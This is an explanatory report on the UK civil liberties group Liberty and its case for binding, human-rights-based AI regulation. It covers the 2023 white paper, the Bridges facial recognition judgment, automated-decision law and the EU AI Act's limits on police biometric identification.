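# Liberty's case for human-rights-based AI regulation in the UK

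## Liberty and the UK's approach to regulating AI

Liberty is a British civil liberties organisation that wants Parliament to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through binding law grounded in human rights, and to ban some uses of it. In March 2023, the government instead left AI to existing regulators and gave them a set of principles with no legal force. Police facial recognition, one of the disputed uses, had reached the courts by then, and the government has since promised a law on it.

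Liberty began in 1934 as the National Council for Civil Liberties, in response to what it calls "brutal police attempts to stop people protesting". In its strategy for 2023 to 2027, Liberty (2022) reported more than 15,000 members and over 200,000 supporters. It takes no government money, according to Liberty's *Who we are and what we do*. Its lawyers bring test cases against public bodies, while its policy staff answer government consultations, brief parliamentarians and give evidence to select committees. In its current strategy, Liberty (2026) lists guardrails for data and AI among its priorities, with biometrics (identifying people from bodily features) and predictive policing as examples. Liberty also funds a unit of journalists, Liberty Investigates, which it set up in 2019. Other Liberty staff make no decisions about the unit's work, though they may use a story in campaigns or litigation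 once it is published, according to Liberty Investigates' *Relationship to Liberty*.

### The March 2023 white paper

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the government's plan to Parliament on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, a statement of policy open to consultation. The starting point of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a complaint from industry. AI already fell under laws on data protection, equality, product safety and consumer rights, but different regulators enforced them, sometimes inconsistently, and some risks lay in the gaps between one regulator's remit and the next. Ministers proposed to give all these regulators the same five cross-sectoral principles:

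- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and securely for as long as anyone uses it, and those responsible should keep reassessing its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
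- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge a harmful decision.

On the last of these, the UK government added that its approach would not, for now, create new rights or routes to redress.

Ministers planned no new AI regulator because they thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing experts. Bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would interpret the principles for their own fields, publish guidance and use the powers they already had. A team inside government would monitor the results. The white paper gave the example of a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants and might disadvantage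 groups that employers have passed over in the past. With the government's support and encouragement, regulators could issue joint guidance on what such a company should tell applicants, how it should check for bias and how applicants could contest a rejection.

Ministers described their approach as "regulating the use – not the technology". They declined to label whole sectors or technologies as high-risk. Software that spots scratches on machinery in a power station is less dangerous than the label "critical infrastructure" suggests, and a chatbot for a clothes shop needs lighter rules than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. Regulators were also to consider the benefits lost by not using AI. Because of this approach, the government planned no blanket rules for particular technologies, and it gave facial recognition as an example. For the same reason, it did not set a strict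 legal definition of AI but described it by two characteristics: adaptivity, because systems learn patterns that their makers may not foresee, and autonomy, because some act without continuous human control.

The government also planned no legislation at first. Donelan wrote in her foreword that rushing to legislate "would risk placing undue burdens on businesses", and the department argued that rigid requirements would slow the response to later advances. After a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to place regulators under a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring suggested that the voluntary arrangement worked. Some regulators had warned that without such a duty they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles at all. The duty would only have required a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, and the regulator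 could still have concluded that its sector needed no action on one or more of them.

According to the official page for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023), the consultation drew 409 responses. The government published its reply on 6 February 2024. In its response to the consultation, Liberty (2023) argued that the starting point should have been human rights rather than innovation.

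### The law that already applied

The principles added to laws that already bound anyone using AI. For a public body such as a police force, these include the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for public authorities to act incompatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the interference is in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society.

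The condition about law requires more than the authority having a power to act. The Court of Appeal applied settled principles on this point in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the leading British judgment on facial recognition. The rules must be public, allow people to foresee how they may be affected, and limit official discretion so that the reach of a power does not depend on the will of whoever holds it. The rules need not be in an Act of Parliament or answer every question in advance. A police force's own published policy can count as law for this purpose.

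Necessity is largely a matter of proportionality, which British courts assess by asking four questions. They ask whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective, whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved the objective without an unacceptable loss, and whether the outcome strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. A court reaches these questions only if the interference has a proper legal basis.

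Public bodies are also bound by the Public Sector Equality Duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty originated in the 1999 report of the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, which found institutional racism in the police. Ministers later had the same "due regard" wording in mind for AI regulators. It governs how a body makes a decision but leaves the outcome to the body. The courts have nonetheless given the duty some force by holding that a public body must consider equality before it adopts a policy and keep doing so afterwards, cannot delegate the task, and may have to obtain information it lacks.

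In 2023, UK data protection law restricted decisions made by a computer alone more tightly than those a person made with a computer's help. Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation covered solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as an instant online refusal of credit. An organisation could make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. It also had to provide safeguards, including the chance to have a human review the decision. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers policing, similarly prohibited significant decisions by a computer alone unless the law required or authorised them.

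Partly automated decisions fell outside these special rules. If an official considered a computer's score and then genuinely made the decision, the organisation had to meet only the general requirements of data protection law, such as fair and lawful processing. Police facial recognition in Britain is normally partly automated in this sense, because an officer looks at a match before anyone acts on it. But the police had to meet a stricter standard when they used biometric data to identify someone. The use had to be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement and meet one of a list of further conditions, and the force needed a suitable policy document. Before any high-risk processing, the force also had to assess the risks to people's rights in writing.

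### Live and retrospective facial recognition

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face and compares the measurements with those taken from stored pictures. Each comparison produces a score for how alike the two faces are, and the user chooses the score at which the system reports a match. The system flags the wrong people if this threshold is too low and misses people it should have found if it is too high.

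Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, the set of facial images that the police have chosen for the occasion, and alerts an officer to possible matches. Retrospective facial recognition works on existing pictures, which can come from CCTV or social media accounts, according to Liberty's guide *Police use of facial recognition technology*. Some forces have also tried a phone app that lets an officer photograph a person's face and check it against a database. Liberty notes in the same guide that no statute deals specifically with any of these uses, so the police rely on their general common law powers, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law.

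### The Bridges case

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force used it on about 50 occasions, mostly with cameras on vans or poles at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Watchlists usually held between 400 and 800 people. They included suspects, people wanted on warrants and missing persons, but also people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. When a face matched nobody on the watchlist, the system immediately deleted the data for that face.

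Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said that the cameras had scanned him twice. On 21 December 2017, he came within a few feet of the van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, before realising what it was. The system produced ten possible matches that day, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, he attended a protest outside a defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena. The system correctly identified a woman there who had been convicted of making a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and the police took no further action. Because of the automatic deletion, nobody could check whether the system had scanned Bridges, but the force accepted his account.

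Liberty's lawyers represented Bridges. The Divisional Court dismissed his claim on 4 September 2019, finding the legal framework sufficient and the use of the cameras proportionate. He appealed on five grounds, and on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed three of them.

The main issue was privacy. The police relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Catt*, which had accepted general data protection law and police guidance as an adequate basis for keeping notes on a peace campaigner's attendance at demonstrations. Bridges's lawyers relied on a European case about the indefinite retention of fingerprints and DNA. The judges placed facial recognition between the two. It was new and automated, used sensitive data, and captured large numbers of people, the vast majority of no interest to the police, so it needed tighter rules than the force had. The court found that individual officers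 had "too much discretion" over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One watchlist category, for people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could cover almost anyone. The force's documents mostly described where the technology had already been used, from concerts to indoor arenas, and set no limit on where it could be used. The interference with privacy was therefore not in accordance with the law.

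The data protection ground succeeded as a result. The force had written its impact assessment assuming that it was complying with Article 8, so it had failed to assess the risks properly or plan for them.

On equality, the court held that South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no sign of bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% of those for men. The judges noted that he had no figures for people who had walked past without setting off an alert, which were needed to measure bias in this way. The manufacturer would not disclose the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The court said that this might be understandable but did not relieve the police of their own duty. Having an officer check each match did not relieve them of it either,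 because people also make mistakes in identification. The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not alleged that it was.

Barristers at Deka Chambers, in *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), called the result "a narrow victory", and the court left the police considerable scope to use the technology. Both sides accepted that the force had the power to use live facial recognition. The judges rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. They held that the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that the same effect on thousands of others did not give it more weight. They also rejected a complaint about the force's policy document on sensitive data.

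The Court of Appeal did not require an Act of Parliament, and it left open whether the missing rules belonged in a national code or in each force's policies. The ICO had cited a European ruling that required a court or an independent body to review officials' requests for communications data before they could obtain it. The Court of Appeal distinguished that case, partly because it concerned covert surveillance. It declined to consider what would happen if the police linked the country's CCTV network to facial recognition software. It also ruled only on live facial recognition, although the force used the technology in another way too.

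Bridges originally asked for damages, but the parties eventually agreed that a declaration was the only remedy he needed. The court adopted the version the police had proposed and did not forbid them to use the cameras again.

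## Why Liberty wants binding rules instead of principles for regulators

In its June 2023 response to the white paper consultation, Liberty argued that the cross-sectoral principles would not protect people unless they were legally binding, and that some were too weak to protect people even if every regulator applied them. It still thought principles and guidance "preferable to the current situation" and accepted that AI could create jobs and make public services more efficient.

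### Innovation as the aim and the measure of success

Liberty thought the UK should lead the world in AI by setting the best standards of protection, whereas the government wanted to lead mainly by making innovation easier. AI changes how public bodies make decisions about millions of people, so Liberty wanted ministers to start with human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law.

The aim also affected when ministers would legislate. They promised to check that the framework "operates proportionately and supports innovation", and might drop the planned duty on regulators if the voluntary arrangement worked. Liberty pointed out that the arrangement could count as working because it helped the economy, even if regulators failed to hold anyone to account for harm. In its February 2024 reply, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called its approach "pro-innovation and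 pro-safety" and promised to consult on how to assess it. The department accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory rules, but said it would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". This left the test for legislating open, as Liberty had feared.

Liberty also complained that ministers had been steadily removing human rights from their plans. The National AI Strategy of 2021 had promised to protect "our fundamental values" and help innovation. In evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee in November 2022, Liberty criticised the strategy for coupling these aims, and for suggesting that human rights mattered to international rules on AI but not to British ones. The white paper then left human rights out of the five principles, explaining that the government expected regulators "to adhere to existing law" when applying them.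 In June 2023 Liberty joined the legal charity Public Law Project and other groups in a paper called *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper*, which said the government's plan missed "a vital opportunity".

The government's explanation is correct for public authorities. The Human Rights Act binds them whether or not a white paper mentions it, so Liberty's remark that the phrase "human rights" appears only a handful of times proves little. The explanation is weaker for private companies. In February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti told Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, that the Act's limits left a potential gap where private bodies use AI. He replied that equality law binds them, particularly as employers (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Data protection law binds them too, but neither law covers the full range of Convention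 rights.

Neither side offered much evidence about how regulation affects innovation. Liberty relied on work by the law professor Karen Yeung and colleagues, who noted that legal limits on emissions had helped create a market for cleaner technology. That example shows that rules can create demand for new products, but not what a general AI law would cost everyone else. The government's 2024 reply cited support from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all had an obvious interest in light rules.

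### Transparency and fairness

Liberty objected that asking only for "appropriate" transparency let the people who run a system decide how much to disclose. It also argued that tying disclosure to risk was circular, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a system is risky until they know something about it. Liberty wanted legislation to require a prominent, clear notice that an organisation is using AI, with information on how to complain or appeal. It did not ask for publication of every technical detail.

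Public bodies had a poor record of volunteering this information. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, reported that even people working closely with the government on AI policy could not find out which departments used AI. The Cabinet Office later piloted the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools. Campaigners asked ministers to make it compulsory, but it was still optional in June 2023. The Public Law Project had meanwhile built its own register of government systems, and Liberty thought small charities should not have to do this work. In February 2024 the government required central departments to use the standard, but it did not put the requirement in statute.

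Private suppliers are another obstacle because they can refuse to disclose data and code on commercial grounds, as the maker of South Wales Police's software did in the Bridges case. Liberty suggested requiring companies that sell AI to public bodies to disclose information as part of the purchase.

On fairness, Liberty argued that it is not enough for a system to treat people equally if the system itself does harm. It quoted European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, as saying that "it is possible to have harmful systems that give fair outputs". One of the network's examples was software that allocates subprime loans. These loans mostly go to people already financially vulnerable, many of them people of colour, and spreading the loans evenly between groups would not make them less exploitative.

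Liberty saw a related problem in the data, where some groups can appear too rarely or too often. Facial recognition can work badly for groups who appear too rarely in the pictures used to train it. People who claim benefits or use public drug services leave more records with the state than those who pay for private care. In one American case, a system for flagging children at risk used records from public services but not from private rehabilitation centres, so it had more information about poorer families.

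Liberty's main British example was the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police database of people officers thought were in gangs or likely to commit violence. Amnesty International found in 2018 that 78% of the people on it were Black males and 15% were children, some as young as 12. Being on the list could get someone excluded from school, evicted or even deported. The ICO ruled the same year that the Matrix had breached data protection law since its creation. After a legal challenge over race, the force conceded in 2022 that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and agreed to remove more than a thousand names.

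The figures show the harm that police data can do, and a predictive system trained on such data could repeat that harm. But they are weaker evidence that Britain needs a new AI law, because Liberty described a database, and existing law eventually dealt with it.

### Regulators and the duty to have due regard

The white paper gave most of the work to regulators without promising them more money, although the government admitted that some might lack expertise in AI. Liberty said that ICO investigations were slow and getting slower. Most people harmed by an AI system could not wait and keep pressing the ICO the way an organisation with paid staff could.

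The number of bodies involved was another difficulty. Liberty cited a House of Lords committee's count of more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes with some role in overseeing technology for policing and justice alone. When the committee tried to draw a family tree of them, Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser for policing, said it might be "more of a family bush". Liberty expected the same confusion elsewhere if regulators as different as the Food Standards Agency and the dentists' regulator each applied optional principles to a different extent, which would deny businesses the clarity ministers had promised.

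The department answered part of this in February 2024 by announcing £10 million to build regulators' skills, issuing guidance on applying the principles and asking some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It was also setting up a central team to coordinate regulators and look for gaps. None of these measures gave a regulator new legal powers.

The government's possible next step, a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles, would not have given regulators many binding rules either. Liberty called it a "bare minimum safeguard", first because a duty to consider the principles could only be as good as the principles themselves. Liberty also had long experience of a similar duty, the Public Sector Equality Duty, which it regularly uses to bring legal challenges against discriminatory policies. It values that duty but warned against treating it as a "magic bullet".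 It cited research by the Criminal Justice Alliance, which found that the Home Office, police forces and other bodies often failed to comply fully. Public bodies commonly show compliance by writing an equality impact assessment. The alliance found that they often wrote these without consulting the people affected, and tended to publish them after making the decision, if at all. Campaigners then had to use freedom of information requests or begin legal action to see them.

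The Bridges case supports both parts of this view. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by failing to investigate bias, but it ruled more than three years after the force began its trials. The duty proposed for AI would probably have been even weaker, because it would have applied to the regulator rather than to the organisation using the system.

### Why Liberty does not want to leave standards to the courts

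When the Lords committee raised doubts about the law on policing technology, the government suggested the courts could clarify it. Liberty replied that this treats a technology as lawful until somebody proves otherwise. A legal challenge needs a suitable client and money, and cuts to legal aid have made money harder to find. Claimants are also limited in the arguments they may raise. In Liberty's view, ministers should set the standards, with scrutiny from Parliament, before public bodies start using a system.

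Liberty added that winning a case may change little. South Wales Police still used live facial recognition after Bridges, as did other forces, and some police acquired retrospective and handheld versions. The court had not forbidden the cameras and had left the police to decide how to fill the gaps in their rules, so the forces were not defying it. The example better supports the narrower point that a judgment on one force's past conduct leaves someone else to write the rules for the future. Litigation over the Gangs Matrix achieved more, but only four years after the ICO had found the matrix unlawful.

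### Automated decisions and human review

Liberty wanted to abolish the distinction that data protection law drew between solely and partly automated decisions. It argued that both carry similar risks, because a tool meant to assist a decision can end up determining it. People tend to approve a computer's suggestion instead of treating it as one factor among several, a tendency known as "automation bias". A police officer might arrest someone because the software recommends it and the officer is afraid to go against apparently better intelligence. Officials are also often short of time and know little about how the system works, partly because manufacturers restrict information.

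To support this, Liberty cited a 2019 research summary in which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, reported that people often rely more on a machine's advice over time and question it less. Liberty gave no figures for how often officials in Britain overrule such systems, and its example of the arrest was hypothetical. But the Court of Appeal had made a similar point in Bridges when it held that a human check did not excuse the police from testing their software for bias.

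Abolishing the distinction would have a drawback that Liberty did not discuss. If the 2023 limits on solely automated decisions also covered partly automated ones, a caseworker who consulted a risk score before deciding a benefit claim would need a specific legal ground for doing so, such as authority in legislation. That may be right for benefits and policing, but it would also affect many decisions in which a computer plays only a small part.

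The law has since moved the other way on decisions made by computers alone. It used to prohibit significant decisions of this kind unless an exception applied. In 2023 Liberty opposed a data protection bill that would have allowed most of them, but not those in a category considered risky. That bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made much the same change. An organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision without human involvement if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or biometric data used to identify someone.

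The Act keeps the distinction that Liberty wanted to remove, but it treats a decision as solely automated if no human had a "meaningful" part in it. Having an official approve every result without thinking should therefore not be enough to avoid the special rules. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the protection inadequate. It asked for stronger rules and said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" did not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee shared Liberty's worry about human review, but it proposed making the review more genuine rather than applying the same rules to decisions with and without it.

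### Liberty's alternative

Liberty ended its submission by outlining an alternative. High-level principles, broader than the government's five, would cover all AI, and specific legislation would address the harms likely in each context. The law would also ban some uses. Human rights and what Liberty calls "anti-oppression" would apply from the design stage onwards. For public bodies, this would include asking whether the policy behind a system is necessary and proportionate, since an efficient system can still serve a policy that violates rights.

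Elsewhere in its submission, Liberty mentioned tools the law could use. One is the assessment that Canada's government departments must complete, which scores the risk of an automated system, taking account of its effect on people's freedom, health and finances. Others are the rights to get an explanation, to object and to ask for a human decision.

Liberty was more cautious about enforcement. It said it "would also consider supporting" a regime with independent, properly funded regulators that had powers to investigate and enforce, but did not say whether these should be new bodies or existing ones with more money and stronger powers. This caution is a little surprising, because Liberty had complained so much about weak regulators. Without such regulators, most of the new rules would depend on court cases, which Liberty thought inadequate.

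Liberty's outline has more in common with the white paper than the tone of the submission suggests. Both would adapt general principles to each sector, and Liberty said that an "open, flexible regime" was compatible with strict bans. Liberty and the government disagreed about whether the principles should be binding and whether the law should ban some technologies altogether.

### The position in late 2026

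The UK still has no general AI law, and the government has not introduced a bill for one. Labour, which came to power in July 2024, promised narrower legislation in that month's King's Speech, for developers of the most powerful AI models. The previous government had already made a case for binding requirements on these companies in its February 2024 reply. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that no bill had appeared more than two years after the speech. Some parliamentarians wanted a wider bill. A speech in the Lords on 4 June called for one that was "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" and for an end to the "wait-and-see" approach (Hansard, 2026).

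Narayan defended the existing system before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. He said that developers and users of AI have the same legal responsibilities as people using any other statistical method. He preferred to identify particular harms and address them sector by sector. His example was online safety, where officials had noticed that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and ministers had asked Parliament for powers to bring them under it.

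The example shows that the government can act quickly once it has found a gap. Narayan was less convincing on how it would find the others. MPs had asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation in 2023, but he told the committee that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole. He also could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps of their own. When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could stop an AI system before anyone used it, the only rules that came to mind were the conditions on automated decisions in the 2025 Act. He said most regulators check compliance after release. The government's AI Security Institute tests powerful models before release, but developers cooperate voluntarily.

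The committee also asked about the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on AI and human rights. The Council, which is separate from the EU, also produced the European Convention on Human Rights. The UK has signed the AI convention but not ratified it. Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" to putting it into effect but said the work was extensive. He said it was "an open question" whether the UK would extend the convention's obligations to the whole private sector.

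The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after taking more than 70 pieces of written evidence and holding ten oral sessions. It called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The bill would ban the most dangerous uses, require prior approval for other high-risk systems, apply lighter rules to low-risk ones and give full effect to the Council of Europe convention. The committee was also more concerned than Liberty had been about the companies that develop AI, which it said could pass too much of the liability to the organisations that use their systems.

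A committee of MPs and peers from several parties had therefore reached much the same view of the existing law as Liberty, and was firmer about a regulator. The two views were not wholly independent, since the committee's specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, whose work Liberty had quoted several times in 2023. The campaign groups listed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) for 29 October were Glitch, Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, but not Liberty. Liberty is also not among the 2026 witnesses on the inquiry page for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*.

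A second committee soon criticised the law for different reasons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced models. The gaps it listed included the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous ones. It also argued that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, which partly supports Liberty's claim that protection and innovation can go together.

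The government's response to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. It had not appeared when ten campaigners and academics wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December. They asked for a bill with bans, mandatory duties at every stage from development to use, and an independent regulator. They also asked for the UK to ratify the convention. Liberty did not sign the letter, although most of these demands match its 2023 submission.

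## The uses of AI Liberty wants banned, and its comparison with the EU AI Act

In June 2023, Liberty asked for binding rules, but it also doubted that "regulation can fix the harms of some AI systems" and wanted the government to ban those systems. The white paper had taken the opposite approach by regulating uses rather than technologies.

Liberty named facial recognition and predictive policing, which means using software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, as uses of AI that should be banned. It argued that more openness about facial recognition would not be enough, because the technology always involves processing the biometric data of thousands of people and changes the nature of public space. Passers-by can miss the small signs police put up near their cameras, and officers might detain someone for turning away. Liberty also objected that police forces introduced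 the technology through operations they called trials. By the time anyone had evidence of the results, the cameras had become normal and Parliament had missed the chance to discuss whether to allow them. Liberty was concerned that predictive policing systems would learn from the records of racist policing.

Liberty's argument about facial recognition went further than the Court of Appeal did in Bridges, where the judges refused to find the two deployments disproportionate. The argument also applies better to live facial recognition than to retrospective searches, in which police start with a picture of one person.

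Liberty was less clear about how far the bans should extend. Its "areas of high concern" included any AI system that engages the rights in the Human Rights Act. Banning all such systems would rule out a lot of government software, including some that Liberty accepted could make public services more efficient.

### The EU text that Liberty cited

Liberty used the EU's AI Act to show that legislators could separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. It called the Act "recently passed", but in the next paragraph said the Act "has proposed" a complete ban on anyone using real-time remote biometric identification in public. The Act uses this term for identifying people at a distance, without significant delay, from features such as the face. The term includes live facial recognition.

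The Act had not passed in June 2023, when the European Parliament had only adopted its position for negotiations with the governments of the member states. The first draft, in 2021, had proposed banning some forms of public facial recognition, according to *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi). Parliament wanted a full ban on real-time use. Negotiators departed from that position in December 2023 after a three-day session, and Parliament passed the final law in March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*.

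Two other bans that Liberty had listed also became much weaker. One would have covered most identification after the event, which the final Act permits under conditions. The other was on emotion recognition. The final Act bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, but leaves out the proposed ban on its use by police and border officials. In 2023, Liberty was therefore comparing the white paper with a stricter text than the one that became law, though it was right that the EU would prohibit some uses of AI outright.

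### Live identification by police under the final Act

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
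- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence that is listed in Annex II of the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II covers terrorism, murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, child sexual exploitation, kidnapping and hostage-taking, and organised or armed robbery. It also covers trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs or nuclear material, along with hijacking, sabotage, environmental crime and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. Taking part in a criminal organisation involved in any of these also counts. Theft and burglary are not on the list. The four-year threshold refers to the longest sentence the law allows, so a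 suspect who would probably receive less can still qualify. The threshold is meant to ensure that the offence is serious enough to justify live identification, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*.

Before police could use live identification to look for a murder suspect at a railway station, they would need a national law allowing it for that purpose. Under the Act, each member state decides whether to pass such a law, and can allow fewer uses than the Act does. The police would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency.

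Police would then have to ask a judge or an independent administrative authority for permission and give their reasons. The judge or authority could approve the operation only with evidence that it was necessary, proportionate, and limited to the time, place and people strictly required. In an urgent case, police could begin without permission but would have to request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refused, police would have to stop immediately and delete the data and results.

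Even with permission, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They also cannot rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

There is still little evidence of how strictly authorities will enforce the EU AI Act's bans. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

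### Identification after the event

The Act classes identification from existing pictures as high-risk instead of prohibiting it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police using it to search for a particular suspect or convicted offender must ask a judicial or administrative authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need permission to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

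That exception could be very wide. It would probably cover running a CCTV picture of an unknown burglar through a database of custody photographs, which is a common reason to search. Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but the Act does not limit these searches to a list of serious offences, so the offence can be minor. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

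The rules for searches after the event do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Public authorities using systems already on the market by then may have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus kept the restrictions on live identification. It also extended the list of prohibited practices to include AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

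### The July 2024 letter

Liberty cited the EU as an example again after Labour came to power. On 24 July 2024, it and eight other groups wrote to Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, and Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *UK* (2024), the groups asked ministers to "learn from our European partners" in regulating biometric surveillance, and said the AI legislation promised in the King's Speech was the perfect opportunity. They pointed out that Parliament had passed detailed laws on police use of DNA and fingerprints but none that mentioned facial recognition, even though a camera can capture someone's face without their knowledge.

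The groups described the Act as "an almost total ban" on live facial recognition that allows exceptions for only the most serious crimes and requires a judge to approve each deployment. This made the Act sound stricter than it is. An independent administrative authority can approve a deployment instead of a judge, police can start without approval in an emergency and obtain it afterwards, and one of the exceptions covers missing people, whether or not there has been a crime.

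The letter to London asked for regulation and a meeting, but not directly for a ban. Two days later, the same groups asked the Scottish government in writing to stop Police Scotland from introducing live facial recognition. The requests probably differed because forces in England and Wales already used the cameras and Police Scotland did not.

### The February 2026 proposal

The Home Office began consulting on a law for police facial recognition in December 2025. Liberty's response, *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics, Facial Recognition* (2026), advocated "a model inspired by the EU AI Act". Liberty's proposed law would prohibit live facial recognition by default and allow it only for the Act's three purposes, with the same list of serious offences. Every live use would need independent authorisation, and Liberty accepted the Act's 24-hour rule for emergencies.

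Liberty argued for such a high threshold mainly because police were often using facial recognition to look for people wanted for very minor offences, which it considered disproportionate, and because the European Court of Human Rights said in *Glukhin v Russia* in July 2023 that live facial recognition required "the highest level of justification". That judgment came after *Bridges* and makes Liberty's case for strict limits stronger than it was in 2020. It does not establish that every use is unlawful, because requiring justification implies that some uses could be justified.

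Liberty cited British precedents for independent authorisation, such as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In particularly intrusive cases, that Act requires both a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve a warrant. The commissioner considers whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, and whether the authorities could reasonably get the same result by other means. The comparison has a weakness because these powers mostly concern covert surveillance, a difference that also mattered to the judges in Bridges. But the precedents show that Parliament has been willing to make investigators seek outside permission.

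Retrospective searches would face a lower threshold. Liberty suggested allowing them for a "qualifying offence" under section 65 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which broadly means burglary and serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences. This would match the threshold for keeping DNA profiles and fingerprints. For example, police could search stored images for a burglar, but could not use live cameras to do so.

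### Where Liberty is stricter than the Act, and where it is not

The offence threshold makes Liberty's proposal stricter than the Act on retrospective searches, but the proposal is more lenient on authorisation. The Act will require independent approval for some of these searches, whereas Liberty said that such approval was "not feasible", without explaining why. The number of searches may be the reason, but the Act deals with this partly by exempting initial identifications and allowing 48 hours to make a request. Liberty did not discuss whether a similar arrangement could work in Britain.

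Liberty wanted a complete ban on facial recognition at protests, which the Act does not impose. Under the Act, a court could still authorise police to use live identification at a demonstration, for example to find a terrorism suspect. Liberty argued that attending a protest reveals a person's political views, often to the authorities the person opposes, and that people may stay away if they expect to be identified. It cited a 2019 survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel in which 38% of 16- to 24-year-olds said they would avoid events where police were using live facial recognition. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and the question covered events in general, so the survey is only indirect evidence of an effect on protests.

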